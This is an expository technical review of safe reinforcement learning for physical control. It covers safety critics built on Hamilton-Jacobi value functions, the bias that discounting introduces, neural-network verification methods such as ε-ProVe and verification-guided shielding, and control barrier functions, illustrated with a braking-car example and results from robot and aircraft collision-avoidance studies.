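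The safety value equation lacks this property. Suppose a car is parked 10 m from the wall with its engine off. Its next state is the same state, so the equation becomes V = min{10, V}. The correct answer is 10, but 3 and −50 also satisfy the equation. If a network's initial estimate is −50, training on this equation will not correct it. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from the margin, which is never below the true value. A network cannot rely on a good start, because its initial estimates are arbitrary and training changes them for many states at once.

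Exact false solutions are conservative, meaning they can underestimate the true safety value but never overestimate it. In any exact solution, V is no larger than the current margin and no larger than V at the best next state. V is therefore no larger than any margin reached by following the best actions, and so no larger than the true safety value. In the extreme case, a false solution classifies every state as unsafe.

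### Discounting and the doomed states it hides

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the equation learnable by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·margin(x) + γ·min{margin(x), max over actions of V(next state)}.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ it ends, and only the current margin counts. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, also obtains a contraction with a unique solution from a related discounted problem.

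At γ = 0.9, the parked car's equation is V = 1 + 0.9·min{10, V}, which now has only one solution, V = 10. One update changes a starting guess of −50 to −44, so the error falls from 60 to 54. In general, taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges the difference between two estimates, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it.

Discounting biases the critic toward classifying states as safe. Suppose a state has a margin of 10 and its best next state has a value of −1. The true safety value is −1, so failure is unavoidable. At γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, and the critic classifies the state as safe. At γ = 0.99, it gives 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89, which has the correct sign.

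Discounting mixes the safety value with the present margin, which is never smaller than the safety value, so discounting can only raise the result. An exact solution of the discounted equation therefore never classifies a safe state as unsafe, but it may classify doomed states as safe. This error is more dangerous than the opposite one, which occurs in the undiscounted equation's false solutions.

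The bias grows with the time left before failure. If the margin stays at 10 for k steps and then drops to −1 for good, the discounted value is 10 − 11γᵏ. This is negative only while γᵏ is greater than 10/11, which limits how early even a perfectly trained critic can detect a doomed state. The last column of the table gives the worst-case number of updates of the whole state space needed to halve an error.

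| Discount factor γ | Earliest recognition before failure | Updates to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | not before failure | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 9 steps | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 95 steps | about 693 |
| 0.9999 | 953 steps | about 6,931 |

At ten decisions per second, nine steps last only 0.9 seconds, so a car that needs four seconds to stop would get its warning far too late.

The usual fix is to start training with a low γ, so that the estimates settle quickly, and then raise it toward 1. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, but the updates contract less, as the table shows, so the designer trades speed and stability for accuracy. Another fix is to require a value above some positive threshold instead of above zero. In the example, at γ = 0.99, a state 20 steps from failure has a discounted value of about 1, and a state 100 steps from failure has a value of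 about 6. A threshold high enough to reject both would also reject many safe states with small margins.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the discounted equation to cars that must swerve around a sudden obstacle on a slippery road. A car can miss the obstacle and still spin out of control, so the margin is a smooth version of the smaller of two numbers, the clearance around the car and its distance from instability. The dynamics have too many variables for a grid, so the team learned the safety value from recordings of a real car in extreme manoeuvres. In simulation and on the road, a controller trained with this value as a safety cost reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger margins. These results are for the complete controller and do not measure how accurately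 the critic placed the boundary.

### Binary and probability critics

A critic can also keep the undiscounted equation and deal with the false solutions by making safety binary, as in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024). The margin is +1 for every state that has not failed and −1 for every state that has, and the critic classifies each action as safe or unsafe.

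This equation still has many solutions, but Castellano and colleagues prove that the only useless one classifies everything as unsafe. In every other solution, the states classified as safe form an invariant set, meaning that a controller that starts in the set and takes only actions classified as safe stays in it and never fails. No state outside the set can reach it. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many actions.

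Such a set need not be the best-possible safe set. For a car that cannot reverse, d ≥ v²/10 + 10 is also a solution. Full braking keeps the car inside this region, and no car outside can enter it because no action increases d − v²/10. A critic with this boundary would never cause a crash, but it would always stop the car at least 10 m early.

To avoid the useless solution, the training data include some states that the designer already knows to be safe, such as states near the resting point of a stable controller. If a known-safe state can be reached from another state without a failure on the way, the equation makes that other state safe too, so a few examples can establish a large region. The algorithm works as follows:

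1. Train the classifier on the known-safe states.
2. Run episodes in which the agent picks at random among the actions currently classified as safe.
3. Use the equation to label the observed steps, and add those labelled unsafe to the training data.
4. Retrain until the classifier reproduces all labels, recalculate the labels, and repeat until they no longer change.

Castellano and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with two state variables and five possible motor torques. They compared it with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues at γ = 0.9999. The binary critic caused fewer failures during training and afterwards kept almost every episode safe, while still allowing a wide choice of actions. The discounted critic reached complete safety only with high thresholds that left the agent fewer actions. But the theorem requires a solution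 that is exact at every state, and the algorithm checks only the steps it has collected. A solution that passes this check is close to exact on a pendulum with two variables, but may be far from exact on a robot with dozens.

In random environments, a critic can estimate the probability of avoiding failure. Ganai and colleagues (2023) prove that this probability also follows a one-step rule. The probability of survival is zero in a failed state and otherwise equals its average over the possible next states. This rule has the same weakness, since for a parked car it reduces to p = p. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) has this problem with its own measure of lasting safety and uses a discounted substitute that still has a probabilistic meaning. Many critics of this type discount future failures. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100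 steps counts as a risk of only 37%.

### Operators that keep the sign

Several papers from 2026 look for an update rule, or *operator*, that is a contraction but does not move the boundary. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) discounts each future margin according to how far ahead it lies and then takes the smallest result. The discount factors are positive, so they cannot change a margin's sign, and a path still gets a negative value if and only if it fails.

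They work in continuous time and prove their results for reaching a target, but state that avoiding failure is analogous. In discrete time, the avoidance version is V(x) = min{margin(x), γ·max over actions of V(next state)}. They prove that their operator has exactly one fixed point, that repeated updates converge to it, and that it equals the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi value. In a test on a double integrator (a point whose acceleration the controller sets), the zero level set matched the one from a Hamilton-Jacobi solver.

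The correct sign is still hard to learn when the value is close to 0. For the car parked 10 m from the wall, the only solution to V = min{10, 0.9V} is 0. Over an infinite horizon, every safe state has the value 0, because discounting shrinks even a large margin toward 0 when it lies far enough in the future. Only states that have failed or can no longer avoid failure have negative values, and a state whose margin drops to −1 after k steps has the value −γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is −0.37 for a failure 100 steps away and −0.007 for one 500 steps away, so a network that is wrong by 0.01 can miss the more distant failure. With a finite horizon, safe states keep positive values, but failures beyond the horizon do not count.

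*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the opposite arrangement. It starts from a base set and gives a state the value βᵏ, with β between 0 and 1, if the system starting there first reaches the base set after k steps without having failed. If the system never does, the state gets 0. The update is a contraction, and for a fixed policy the discount does not change which states have a positive value. The values of safe states fade with distance from the base set, so an inaccurate network is more likely to miss a remote safe state than a remote danger, and its errors tend to be conservative. In a random environment, though, a positive value only means that the policy has some chance of reaching the base set safely.

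Two other approaches change the problem the network solves. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest margin with a cost that accumulates along the path, the form used in ordinary reinforcement learning. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly where the system can reach the target set within the horizon. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backward from the end of a limited time span. Because the calculation has a definite starting point, it needs no discount to converge.

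### Looking many steps ahead

A one-step update also passes information back slowly. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, information about the fall has to pass back through 50 estimates, each of which may be wrong. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training on sequences of random length.

For each training example, the method draws a number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), and records the smallest margin the policy meets in those n steps. The training target is that margin or, with probability δⁿ, the smaller of that margin and the network's estimate for the final state. Because the method evaluates a fixed policy, it finds that policy's boundary rather than the best possible one.

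Chen and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that its solution approaches the policy's true safety value as λ approaches 1. Accuracy and stability therefore depend on separate settings. Their main experiments set both λ and δ to 0.99. The formula in their proof then gives a contraction factor of about 0.5, so each full update roughly halves the error, whereas the discounted equation with γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of it. When λ is below 1, the exact solution can be too high but never too low, so the remaining bias again makes false-safe errors more likely.

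Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, which had to keep its balance or avoid moving obstacles. The unsafe cases came from pushes and other disturbances. The table shows how often each critic misclassified unsafe states as safe. The last column shows results for a critic trained directly on the smallest margin in each recorded run, an approach they consider impractical outside controlled tests.

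| Task | λ-reachability | One-step discounted critic | Trained on recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.21% | 49.31% | 0.09% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.49% | 59.68% | 2.71% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 6.12% | 60.47% | 2.05% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.31% | 45.21% | 19.92% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.54% | 72.20% | 23.21% |

The bias from discounting probably explains only part of the difference. A version of λ-reachability with one-step lookahead missed 47.42% of the unsafe states on simulated flat ground, almost as many as the discounted critic. All critics had the same 2,000 training steps, so the slow spread of information seems to explain most of the difference.

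λ-reachability missed far more unsafe states on the real robot than in simulation. Even the critic trained on recorded outcomes missed about a fifth of the real robot's unsafe states, which suggests that moving from simulation to noisy sensors causes errors that a better equation cannot remove. On real flat ground, a version with an average look-ahead of two steps missed 18.77% of unsafe states, slightly fewer than the version with an average of 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that long predictions learned in simulation fit a real robot's movements less well. Their labels are also estimates, because they assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe.

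### When the policy and its boundary change together

All these methods are simplest for a fixed policy or for the best possible one. During training, the task policy keeps changing, and its boundary moves with it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) learns the policy and its boundary together. It uses a joint value that counts expected task reward only up to a cap, which is the safety value of the current policy. Near the boundary this cap is low, so more reward there does not raise the joint value, and the policy has to become safer instead.

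Rao and colleagues prove that the safety update is a contraction if the policy stays fixed, and that the joint update is one if the safety values stay fixed. They have no such proof for the two updates combined. A tiny change in the joint value can make the policy switch to another action, and the safety value may then jump. They therefore update the safety critic much faster than the joint value, so that the critic can adjust as the policy changes. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that this procedure converges to a set of optimal values under the safety constraint.

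The trained policies committed almost no safety violations in tests with neural networks on continuous control tasks, which the proof doesn't cover because it assumes a finite setting. The safety critic also uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, so its zero level matches the policy's true boundary only as γ approaches 1.

### A threshold on an ordinary value function

A suitable reward removes the need for special operators. Tan and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for each step that avoids failure and 0 for a failure, which ends the episode. The resulting value function is an ordinary discounted sum, so any standard algorithm can learn it.

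From a safe state, the best policy collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). From a doomed state where the agent can survive at most k steps, the sum stops after k terms and equals (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a safe state is worth 100. If every doomed state fails within 10 steps, each is worth at most (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 = 9.56. Any threshold between 9.56 and 100 therefore separates the safe states from the doomed ones.

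A learned value function is never exact, but the gap is wide enough to tolerate some error. If H is the largest number of steps that a doomed state can last, the gap is γᴴ/(1 − γ). Tan and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold exists if the network's error at every state is below half the gap, γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)). For H = 10 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 45.2. Tan and colleagues give it as about 47, next to a mistyped version of the formula, and call it very permissive.

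The condition is permissive only when doomed states fail quickly. For H = 500, the tolerance shrinks to 0.33, because the longest-lasting doomed states have a value of 99.34, close to the 100 of safe states. The condition also applies to the largest error at any state, which can't be determined from the average training error.

H counts decisions, so it depends on how often the controller acts. At 20 m/s, a car just short of the 40 m it needs to stop will hit the wall after almost four seconds of full braking. With ten decisions per second, that is about 40 steps, and the state's value is 33. With 100 decisions per second, it is about 400 steps, and the value is 98. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 50 in their experiments, halfway up the scale. Even with a perfect value function, this threshold identifies a doomed state only if failure is at most 68 steps away. It would work for the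 car at ten decisions per second but would miss many doomed states at 100 decisions per second, unless the designer also raised γ.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) designed a reward that puts the threshold at zero for any H. They point out that discounting shrinks a fixed penalty for failure, so a remote failure hardly lowers the value. Their penalty for failing at step t therefore grows with time, as 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. Each safe step gives a reward of at most 1, so the rewards before a failure can't make up for the penalty, and a doomed state always has a negative value.

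The penalties become very large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 for a failure at the start and about 15,000 for one at step 500, so the method needs a maximum episode length and the state has to include the time. Sue and colleagues concede that a network is unlikely to learn the exact values, and they raise the threshold above zero to compensate. A designer can choose the threshold using held-out data, meaning labelled states not used in training.

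### A perfect score with a poor boundary

Tan and colleagues tested their value functions on the Cart-Pole balancing task, where tilting the pole too far also counted as a failure. They trained networks for two million steps and then sampled states to check the conditions for a barrier function. Each state's score was its learned value minus the threshold of 50, or a rescaled version of that difference. The conditions are that every failed state has a negative score and that every state with a score of zero or more has an action that does not lower the score too fast.

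The table compares three networks, with results averaged over five training runs. The first is a plain network, and the second can only output values from 0 to 100. The third has no such limit but received extra training on sampled failure states, whose correct value is known to be 0.

| Network | Return (maximum 500) | States that meet the conditions | States called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 47.6% | 76.7% |
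| Limited output | 500 | 75.2% | 47.7% |
| Extra training on failure states | 465 | 60.3% | 59.5% |

The network with limited output earned a perfect return of 500, yet it met the conditions on only about 75% of the sampled states. The return shows that the policy can keep the pole up from where its test episodes start. Those episodes end at the first failure, so they never visit most of the unsafe region. The network's values there are guesses, and they do not affect the return.

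The difference mattered when Tan and colleagues used the critics to correct a controller that chose actions at random. Whenever the value of the random action fell below the threshold, they replaced it with the highest-valued action. With the limited-output critic, episodes still lasted only about 21 steps on average.

Combining the limited output with the extra training gave the best critic. It met the conditions on about 100% of the sampled states, although it classified fewer states as safe than some of the others did. It also protected the random controller best, but some episodes still ended in failure. Tan and colleagues attribute these failures to the check, which samples states and can miss the few where the conditions do not hold.

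Tan and colleagues found a similar effect of training data when they trained critics for three simulated walking robots entirely from existing recordings. Without a critic, a random controller rarely kept these robots upright for more than 30 steps. On two of the three robots, critics trained on recordings of random behaviour protected the controller best. They did better than critics trained on recordings of skilled walking, which contain few near-falls.

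## Dividing a policy's inputs into safe and unsafe regions by verification

A safety critic can be wrong at any state where nobody has checked it, and sampling always leaves some states unchecked. *Neural-network verification* addresses a narrower question, but it can cover every input in a region, even though there are infinitely many. It does this by analysing the task policy's own network and proving a statement that holds for the whole region. A designer can repeat this for many regions to divide the input space into parts where the policy provably picks acceptable actions and parts where it may not.

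### What a solver proves about a network

A verification query consists of a trained network, a set of inputs and a forbidden output. If the solver finds an input in the set that produces the forbidden output, it reports SAT (satisfiable), which is the bad result because the query describes the violation. If it proves that no such input exists, it reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable).

Suppose the car chooses once per second between coasting and full braking. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, and a second of coasting uses up 20 m, so it must not coast when it is less than 60 m from the wall. Below 40 m it will crash whatever it does. The query therefore covers distances from 40 to 60 m, and the forbidden output is coasting. At this speed, let a very small network compute

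y = 2·max(0, d − 55) − max(0, d − 40) − 1

and coast if y is positive. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks.

Testing the network at 40, 50 and 60 m gives −1, −11 and −11, but the outputs between these points remain unknown. A solver can instead compute bounds for the whole range. The first term lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 20, so y lies between −21 and 9. This does not settle the query, because the upper bound is positive. The upper bound is loose because it combines the largest first term, at 60 m, with the smallest second term, at 40 m.

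Splitting the range at 50 m solves the problem. Between 40 and 50 m, the first term is 0 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most −1. Between 50 and 60 m, the first term is at most 10 and the second at least 10, so y is again at most −1. The network therefore never coasts in this range. Many solvers similarly compute bounds and split wherever the bounds are too loose.

Practical networks contain hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. No known method avoids this in every case, because a network can encode a logical formula. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems that turn random formulas with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into ReLU networks. Such a network can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution. A solver that answered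 every query quickly would therefore also quickly solve these formulas, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

### When one safe decision implies a safe future

An UNSAT result means that the network picks no forbidden action anywhere in the region, but it covers only a single decision. Whether the car stays safe afterwards depends on how the designer chose the forbidden actions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this single-decision check step-wise verification and describe it as the most mature kind of verification. Multi-step verification also models how the environment responds.

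A designer might forbid coasting only when the car would hit the wall within the next second. A solver could then correctly prove that a network satisfies this rule everywhere, even if the network still coasts into a state where the car can no longer avoid a crash.

A better rule uses the stopping distance and forbids coasting whenever d − v < v²/10. Suppose a solver proves that the network obeys this rule at every state in the best-possible safe set, d ≥ v²/10. Then neither permitted coasting nor full braking leaves the set. The set is invariant under this policy, so a proof about single decisions covers all future time. On ice, stopping distances are longer, so the rule would be wrong, and no analysis of the network could reveal that.

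### Splitting and sampling with ε-ProVe

A SAT result identifies one bad input, but the rest of the region may be almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. To map the region exactly, one can keep halving it until a solver proves each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 234 minutes for a network with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

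Counting a network's unsafe inputs is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, which researchers believe is much harder than finding one. Faster computers would therefore not remove the difficulty. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the count to within a fixed factor.

Their method, ε-ProVe, replaces the solver with random sampling. It starts with a box that contains all inputs of interest and works as follows:

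1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. If no sample produces the forbidden output, label the box safe. If all of them do, label it unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half along one input and repeat the procedure for both halves.
4. Stop splitting when a box reaches a minimum size ε, and leave it out of the safe set.

Suppose a policy wrongly coasts between 55 and 60 m. The box from 40 to 60 m contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the method splits it at 50 m. The nearer half is safe. The farther half is still mixed, so the method splits it again at 55 m, which separates the safe inputs from the unsafe ones.

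The guarantee comes from the same calculation as for repeated tries of a random action. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the probability that all 3,500 samples miss the unsafe part is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 safe boxes, one can be 99.9% confident that none of them is more than 0.5% unsafe.

This still permits false-safe errors. In the range from 40 to 60 m, 0.5% is a strip 10 cm wide. If the policy wrongly coasts only in a strip 1 cm wide, all 3,500 samples miss it about 17% of the time. The 0.5% is also a share of the box's volume, not a measure of how often the car enters that part of it, so a car whose usual route passes through the strip could fail regularly.

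In return, ε-ProVe is fast. On the network that took 234 minutes to map exactly, it needed 0.4 seconds and labelled 78.5% of the inputs safe, while the true share was 79.1%. It took about a minute on a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs. In the survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, while ε-ProVe covered about 90% of the target region in 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02%. PREMAP, which computes bounds on the region, covered about as much in 12.8 seconds with no error.

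### Verification-guided shielding

A map of safe and unsafe inputs can reduce the computation a shield needs. A shield checks the policy's actions and replaces any that break a rule. Checking every decision can take far longer than running the policy, so Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, activate the shield only for inputs where they cannot prove that the policy is safe.

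The main test, Particle World, is a flat arena in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting anything. Four sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle on the left, on the right, above and below. The network takes eight numbers as input, the four distances and the two-dimensional positions of the agent and the target, and has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. At each step the agent moves in one of the four directions, by at most 0.055 units. The rule forbids the agent from moving farther toward an obstacle than the measured distance.

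A rule that looks only one step ahead was too weak for the car, but it is enough here because the agent has no momentum. After a step that ends short of an obstacle, the agent can stop or turn.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and chose the five best. These five reached the target in 91% to 97% of cases and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a solver found inputs on which each one breaks the rule. None of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe on all inputs.

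The two findings are compatible. In separate runs without a shield, the five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of trials, a policy with a rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. The agent may also never meet a given unsafe input, because a solver searches all combinations of sensor readings in the given range, including any that no real arena would produce.

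The method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes that appear safe and boxes that appear unsafe.
2. The solver Marabou checks every box that appears safe. If it finds a violation, the box moves to the unsafe group.
3. A clustering algorithm merges neighbouring unsafe boxes. Particle World produced about 60,000 of them on average, and comparing each new input with such a long list would cancel much of the saving.
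4. A logic program tries to simplify the description of the merged regions.
5. While the agent runs, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does.

Step 2 removes the false-safe errors that remain after sampling. Step 3 can only make the shield more conservative, because a merged region may include safe inputs, on which the shield then runs unnecessarily. Step 4 did not help in practice because checking the simplified formula was slightly slower than checking the regions directly, so the team left this step out of the timing tests.

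For each policy, splitting took four to eight minutes and the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. That is a long time for a network with 32 hidden units, but the work has to happen only once, before the policy is used.

The second test, Mapless Navigation, uses a simulated robot that has seven laser distance readings and can move forward and turn at the same time. The table gives the range across five policies in each test. An overhead of 40× means an episode takes 40 times as much computing time as without a shield.

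| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead with the shield always on | 31–40× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Overhead with the shield on only in unsafe regions | 13–22× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Share of decisions with the shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Basis for labelling a region safe | proof by Marabou | sampling by ε-ProVe |

The saving is large, but Particle World still runs at least 13 times slower with the guided shield than with the policy alone. Much of the remaining work seems unnecessary, because the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions when it was always on, and the guided version activates it for a much larger share of decisions.

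The results for Mapless Navigation have weaker support because Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs there to save time. A region that counts as safe may therefore contain unsafe inputs. The rules for this robot also do not cover some collisions. Its laser beams are 30° apart, so at a distance of two metres there is about a metre between neighbouring beams. An obstacle in that gap does not appear in the input, so even a complete proof could not rule out hitting it.

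The proofs in Particle World may also have a gap, though a smaller one. Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the forbidden action's score exceeded all the others by a certain margin. If they used this margin in all their proofs, a region proved safe could still contain inputs where the forbidden action scores highest by less than that margin.

### Barrier functions built from the unsafe regions

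The unsafe regions can also help correct actions. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) record the sensor readings that lead to collisions during training. They then write a safety property by hand for the neighbourhood of each reading, use ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions there, and remove those regions from the set in which the robot may operate.

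A barrier function is meant to keep the robot inside the remaining set. It equals the squared distance to the nearest detected obstacle minus the square of a required clearance, so it is negative when the robot is too close. If the policy's chosen speed and turning rate would violate the barrier condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change to them that satisfies it.

On a real wheeled robot, this reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to 0% and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. These figures come from ten runs, so the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. In simulation, a similar robot and a water-monitoring boat had no collisions in 100 runs with any of three training methods. Because the experiments compare policies with and without the whole correction layer, they do not show how much the unsafe regions add to an ordinary rule about keeping a distance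 from obstacles.

The theoretical argument is also weaker than the results. The paper argues that the remaining set is a valid safe set because removing closed regions from a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its edges) leaves a compact set. This is false in general, since removing the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6 from the range 0 to 1 leaves two pieces without their inner edges. Even a compact set need not be invariant, because the system can start inside it and then leave, as a car at full speed might.

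The formula for the required clearance is also doubtful. It takes the larger of a hand-set threshold and the squared distance from the robot to the centre of the unsafe region. As printed, the required clearance grows as the robot moves away from the region, which seems to be the opposite of what the method needs.

### Combining verified actions with a model of the aircraft

Connecting proofs about single decisions with a model of the dynamics lets us conclude more about the future. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this for networks that tell a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The failure set contains near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each of the nine possible previous instructions has its own network, with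 four inputs (the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close) and five hidden layers of 25 units.

The first stage divides the input space into cells and uses a solver to list every instruction that the network might give in each cell. If a cell has more than one possible instruction, the method splits it, so small cells end up along the surfaces where the policy's instruction changes. To save time, the method first runs the network at a cell's corners and, if the instructions differ, splits the cell without calling the solver. This stage took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

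These surfaces are not yet a safety boundary. The second stage adds the dynamics and calculates an upper bound P(c) on the probability that a flight starting in cell c ends in a near collision:

P(c) = max over the possible actions in c of Σᵢ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach).

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a certain acceleration of the aircraft. Cells that overlap the failure set have P = 1. The formula uses the worst action the network might take anywhere in the cell and the worst cell each outcome might lead to. It can therefore overestimate the risk but never underestimate it, if the model of the dynamics is correct.

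The car example shows why the first stage matters. In one cell, the car is 50 to 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, on a road that is icy on 5% of days. If the solver proves that the network always brakes fully in this cell, the car crashes only on icy days, so the bound on the crash probability is 0.05. If the network coasts somewhere in the cell, the bound must be calculated as if it coasts everywhere in the cell. The car may then be only 30 m from the wall one second later, so the bound rises to 1.

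Large cells can make such a bound useless. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, the first bound was 1, so the calculation could not rule out that a collision was certain. Katz and colleagues then split the cells from which the same outcome could lead to cells with very different risks. This lowered the bound to about 0.03, using less than 5% as many cells as a uniform fine grid.

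Forty seconds before the aircraft became horizontally close, the highest bound on the probability of a near collision was 0.0605 for the full problem. It applied to a case in which both aircraft were descending fast and the other one was about 660 feet below. This is an upper limit for the worst starting cell, not the share of encounters that end in a near collision. The model is also cautious, with a pilot who reacts late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Random simulations showed the same pattern of dangerous states with somewhat lower probabilities. Calculating the bounds took about ten days on nine processor cores.

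A designer who accepts a risk of δ can treat all cells with P(c) ≤ δ as part of the policy's safe set. Under the model, every error in this boundary is conservative. But the method has the same exponential growth as other grid methods, and Katz and colleagues say that it will not scale well to policies that act on camera images.

### Which networks and properties solvers can handle

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a verification query is. The 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each query covered only small changes to a single image, affecting from one pixel to all 150,528. Dividing a policy's inputs into safe and unsafe regions requires covering the whole operating range, which is practical mainly for policies with few inputs.

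A standard test of this kind uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. One property requires the network to issue an alert whenever another aircraft is directly ahead. When researchers introduced the test, its queries took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries.

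A proof also depends on the solver being free of bugs. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a correct one. It also included networks with deliberately hidden violations to expose solvers that wrongly reported a proof.

Proofs about behaviour over time remain limited to smaller problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. In one of them, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car that follows another at about 30 m/s. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers 50 decisions. It applies only to a narrow range of starting states, in which each car's speed varies by 0.2 m/s.

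Proving safety over more time steps is harder because, at each step, the tool uses a simple shape to enclose all the states the system could have reached, and this shape usually includes some states it could not have reached. The next step starts from this larger set, so the excess can grow until the set touches the failure set even though no real path does.

Policies with memory are harder still to verify, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini list this as an open problem. Such a policy can choose different actions for the same sensor readings, depending on what it observed earlier. A solver would have to cover every memory state that a real history could produce, and there is no efficient way to list them. If the solver also includes impossible memory states, it may report violations that can never happen. Transformers also depend on history, and they use operations that, unlike ReLU, are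 not piecewise linear.

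## Barrier functions and why a policy's own record can supply one

Under full braking, the car never leaves the region d ≥ v²/10. A *barrier function* h extends this idea to other systems. It gives every state a number, and if h meets a condition on how fast it can fall, a controller can provably keep the system among the states where h is zero or more. Engineers write barrier functions by hand for simple systems, but this is very hard for complex ones. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the smallest margin an existing policy reaches from each state is a barrier function.

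### The barrier condition

A barrier function is negative in every failed state. Wherever it is zero or more, at least one available action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the form that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, made standard. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. Deep inside the region h may then fall quickly, but at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

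If h starts at h₀ > 0 and the controller always picks an action that satisfies the condition, the system never reaches the edge of the region. The proof uses the product e^(κt)h, which changes at the rate e^(κt) × (rate of change of h + κh). The condition keeps this rate at zero or more, so the product never drops below h₀. Therefore h(t) ≥ h₀e^(−κt), which is always positive. A start exactly on the edge needs extra assumptions. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the slope of h is not zero there and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous.

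For systems that move in steps, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires an action with h(next state) ≥ βh(x), where β is above 0 and at most 1. If h is zero or more now, taking such an action at every step keeps it zero or more. The paper also requires h to be no larger than the margin at any state, which keeps failed states out of the region.

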